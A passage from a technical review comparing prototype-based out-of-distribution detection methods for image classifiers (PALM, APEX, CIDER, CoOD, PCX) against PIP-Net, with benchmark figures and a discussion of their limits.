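
The contrastive loss pulls images of the same class together without using prototypes. Replacing it with PALM's training lowered the FPR95 by 30 to 39 points, while switching between the two scores changed it by at most 7 points. Most of PALM's advantage comes from its first loss, since it still achieved an FPR95 of 33.8% without the second.

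However, PALM is very sensitive to its temperature setting. The FPR95 was 28.0% at 0.1, but 49.7% at 0.05 and 52.9% at 0.2. A developer with no unfamiliar images to test on could easily choose a bad value, unless accuracy on familiar images also happens to peak at 0.1.

### APEX and colliding prototypes

Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, retrained PALM on CIFAR-100 and found that 55 of its 600 prototypes almost coincided with a prototype of another class (less than about 8° apart). These overlaps mostly involved similar classes, such as leopards and tigers, or roses and tulips. If unfamiliar images tend to land between classes, two classes whose prototypes nearly coincide leave no gap there for detecting such images.

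Peng and colleagues blame the fixed number of prototypes. Their method, APEX, chooses a number for each class before training. It takes features of the class's images from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, and fits them with different numbers of clusters. It then picks the number with the lowest value of

number of parameters × log(number of images) − 2 × log-likelihood

An extra cluster must therefore improve the fit enough to justify its extra parameters.

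This removed all the collisions and lowered the FPR95 from 33.4% to 30.1%. But the closest pair of prototypes was only about 9° apart, so the count of zero depends on the threshold for calling a pair a collision. When Peng and colleagues assigned the same numbers to the wrong classes, 18 collisions remained and the FPR95 was 30.8%. This 0.7-point difference is smaller than the reported variation of 1.3 points, so collisions may do little harm to detection.

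Their second criticism is that PALM learns detailed prototypes and then ignores them when scoring. APEX gives each prototype a quality, which is higher if the prototype is close to its own images and far from other classes' prototypes. It combines the qualities Q of a class's prototypes into a confidence:

confidence of class c = τ_q × log(sum of exp(Q / τ_q) over its prototypes)

The constant τ_q controls how strongly the best prototypes dominate. The OOD score is the smallest value, over all classes, of

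Mahalanobis distance to class c / (1 + α × confidence of class c)

with α set to 0.5. Suppose an image is at a distance of 90 from a class with a confidence of 1.6. Its score is 90 / 1.8 = 50. At the same distance from a class with a confidence of 0.8, it would score 90 / 1.4 = 64. A cut-off of 60 would accept the image in the first case only. This is equivalent to giving the two classes separate cut-offs of 108 and 84 on the plain distance. PIP-Net's evaluation also uses a cut-off per class, but sets it from the class's few lowest scores.

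The new score lowered APEX's FPR95 from 30.1% to 29.3%, again a small change compared with the variation. It lowered CIDER's FPR95 from 47.0% to 43.4%. Most of that gain may come from the Mahalanobis distance, because Ming and colleagues got 44.4% by combining CIDER with the plain version of that distance.

### Results on far and near OOD images

The table gives the FPR95, then the AUROC, both averaged over several foreign datasets. The softmax column is for an ordinary classifier with a cut-off on its highest class probability.

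| Familiar images | Foreign images | Softmax | CIDER | PALM | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 59.0%, 0.907 | 12.6%, 0.976 | 15.0%, 0.976 | AUROC 0.977 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 83.6%, 0.753 | 46.9%, 0.877 | 28.0%, 0.938 | 29.3%, 0.929 |
| ImageNet-100 | Far | – | 37.5%, 0.931 | 33.2%, 0.941 | 32.4%, 0.943 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 87.2%, 0.723 | 77.9%, 0.772 | 64.4%, 0.818 | 63.3%, 0.810 |

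All three methods are much better than the softmax cut-off on far OOD images, but the results don't establish that APEX is better than PALM. Peng and colleagues compare APEX with their own rerun of PALM, which had an FPR95 of 33.4% on CIFAR-100. PALM's published figure of 28.0% is better than APEX's, and PALM's average over three runs was 31.3%.

The advantage of prototypes nearly disappears on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, where the researchers fine-tuned only the last part of a pretrained network. In Lu and colleagues' tests on this set, the standard contrastive loss with a Mahalanobis score matched APEX's FPR95 of 32.4% but had a lower AUROC (0.926).

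Near OOD results are much weaker. In the hardest case, which is obscured in the average, a CIFAR-100 network using PALM accepted 87.3% of CIFAR-10 images. The softmax cut-off accepted 88.1% but had a better AUROC (0.763 compared with 0.723). Softmax also had the better AUROC on the near OOD part of the OpenOOD benchmark for CIFAR-100, with 0.803 compared with 0.769 for PALM and 0.731 for CIDER. On the CIFAR-10 version, PALM beat softmax by 0.930 to 0.880. Spreading the classes apart therefore does not reliably help a network reject new classes of a familiar type.

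### Checking parts and their arrangement

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents CoOD, a method closer to the idea behind PIP-Net. CoOD checks whether an object has the right parts in the right places. It uses CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and needs no further training.

A language model first lists the visible parts of each class, such as the body and handle of a basket. CoOD locates each part in the image, blurs everything else, and uses CLIP to compare the result with the part's description. The part score is the highest value, over all classes, of

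share of the class × average share of its parts

where both kinds of share come from softmax. Suppose a class has a share of 0.8 and its three parts have shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The parts average 0.6, so the score is 0.48. One excellent match cannot make up for several missing parts, whereas in PIP-Net one match can be enough for a high class score.

CoOD's second score checks how the parts are arranged. CoOD matches patches from the image's parts with patches in stored training images, then shifts, rotates and stretches one layout to fit the other. The score falls if the parts still don't line up or their features differ. For example, a cup may have a body and a handle much like a basket's, but its handle is in a different place. PIP-Net cannot detect this difference because its presence scores don't record where each match was. The final score adds the part score to the arrangement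 score, with a weight of 0.5 on arrangement for far OOD images and 0.2 for similar classes.

Liu and colleagues also ran a near OOD test, which PIP-Net lacks, on the 200-species bird dataset. They treated about half the species in each group of related birds as foreign. CoOD had an FPR95 of 22.7% and an AUROC of 0.952, compared with 73.0% and 0.754 for a standard CLIP detector that uses the whole image. With ImageNet as the familiar data and far OOD images, the FPR95 fell from 37.6% to 18.6% and the AUROC rose from 0.902 to 0.962.

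Most of the improvement on birds came from the part descriptions rather than from isolating the parts. A faster version that compares the same descriptions with the whole image already reached 31.7%. CLIP had probably seen many of the foreign species in training, so those species were new only in that they weren't on the list of classes.

The arrangement score matters more for images with familiar parts in impossible positions. Liu and colleagues made such images with an image generator. CoOD accepted 46.4% of them, while the standard CLIP detector accepted 95.5%. However, CoOD processes only 1.5 images per second, compared with 89 for the CLIP detector.

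### Unusual reasons for a prediction

In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023), Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues add prototypes to an ordinary, already trained classifier. Their method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), treats each neuron in a layer as a concept, such as feathers or the colour red. It traces a prediction backwards through the network to calculate how much each concept contributed, called its relevance. A prototype is a typical pattern of relevances for a class.

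PCX finds these patterns by fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the relevances of each class's training images. The score of a new image is its log-likelihood under the mixture for the predicted class:

score = log(sum of λ_i × N(ν; μ_i, Σ_i) over the prototypes)

Here ν denotes the image's relevances, λ_i is the weight of prototype i, and N is the density of a Gaussian with mean μ_i and covariance Σ_i. The difference ν − μ_i shows which concepts the network relied on more or less than is usual for prototype i. In one example, the network classified a photograph as a flamingo but relied more on water and less on redness than is usual for the closest prototype.

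Dreyer and colleagues trained three ordinary networks on the 200 bird species and tested them on scenes, textures and ImageNet photographs without birds. PCX had an average AUROC of 0.980 on these far OOD images, compared with 0.920 for the softmax cut-off on the same networks, so the improvement came from the score alone. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the energy score, a simpler score that combines the pre-softmax outputs for all classes, did slightly better than PCX on average.

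In a harder test, Dreyer and colleagues fitted prototypes to eight ImageNet classes from one family of animals, such as cats or snakes, and treated five other classes from that family as outliers. The AUROC was between 0.709 and 0.828, depending on the network. The networks had learned all these classes during training, so species they had never seen might be harder to detect.

PCX can also show why it missed a foreign image. It accepted one blurry photograph as a Windsor tie because the network had learned to associate blur with that class, which has many low-resolution training images. A developer could then replace those images. PCX's covariances become unstable with few training images, and the bird dataset has only about 30 per species.

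### Four differences from interpretable prototype networks

| Method | What it compares | Matching at test time | Training separates classes for OOD detection | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Patches | Distance | No | None |
| PIP-Net | Patches | Softmax | No | Class score |
| CIDER | Whole images | Distance | Yes | Similarity to k-th neighbour |
| PALM | Whole images | Distance | Yes | Mahalanobis distance |
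| APEX | Whole images | Distance | Yes | Distance adjusted for prototype quality |
| CoOD | Whole image and parts | Softmax, plus alignment of parts | No further training | Parts plus arrangement |
| PCX | Concept use in the whole image | Gaussian likelihood | No | Likelihood under predicted class |

CoOD did well on new bird species, so a method that uses patches or parts can still detect unfamiliar inputs well. How a method combines the matches may matter more than whether it uses patches or parts. CoOD averages over a class's parts and also uses the whole image, while PIP-Net takes each prototype's best match among several hundred patches and adds up the results.

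The effect of softmax matching is harder to judge. CIDER and PALM use softmax in training but distances at test time, so an image can be far from every class. CoOD keeps softmax at test time and still works, which suggests that softmax alone does not explain PIP-Net's failure on medical images. Distances also don't provide zero-score abstention, and these detectors all need a cut-off. CIDER scales every image's feature vector to the same length, which discards the difference between weak and strong features that PIP-Net's designers wanted to keep.

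The evidence is strongest for the training objective, because the CIFAR-100 comparison used the same backbone and score throughout. PIP-Net's losses make patches match prototypes consistently but do not leave space between classes for unfamiliar images. However, CIDER, PALM and APEX also learn only from familiar images, so they can still fail because of feature collapse.

A separate OOD score would be the easiest feature to add to PIP-Net. One could calculate Mahalanobis distances from the backbone features of Baniecki and Biecek's medical networks without retraining them. This would help to show whether the problem lay in the class scores or the features. As with a separate filter, though, the prototypes would not explain the rejections.

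These figures can't be ranked against PIP-Net's published acceptance rates because the experiments differed. The CIFAR experiments used tiny images, different backbones and different foreign datasets. PCX and CoOD used the same bird dataset as PIP-Net, but PCX used other backbones and foreign images, and CoOD used CLIP, with new bird species as the foreign images. The choice of foreign images alone can change the result greatly. The same PALM network accepted 3.3% of house numbers and 64.7% of the Places365 scenes. The main experiments in all five papers also used everyday photographs, so they don't show whether these detectors would have rejected birds after training on X-rays.
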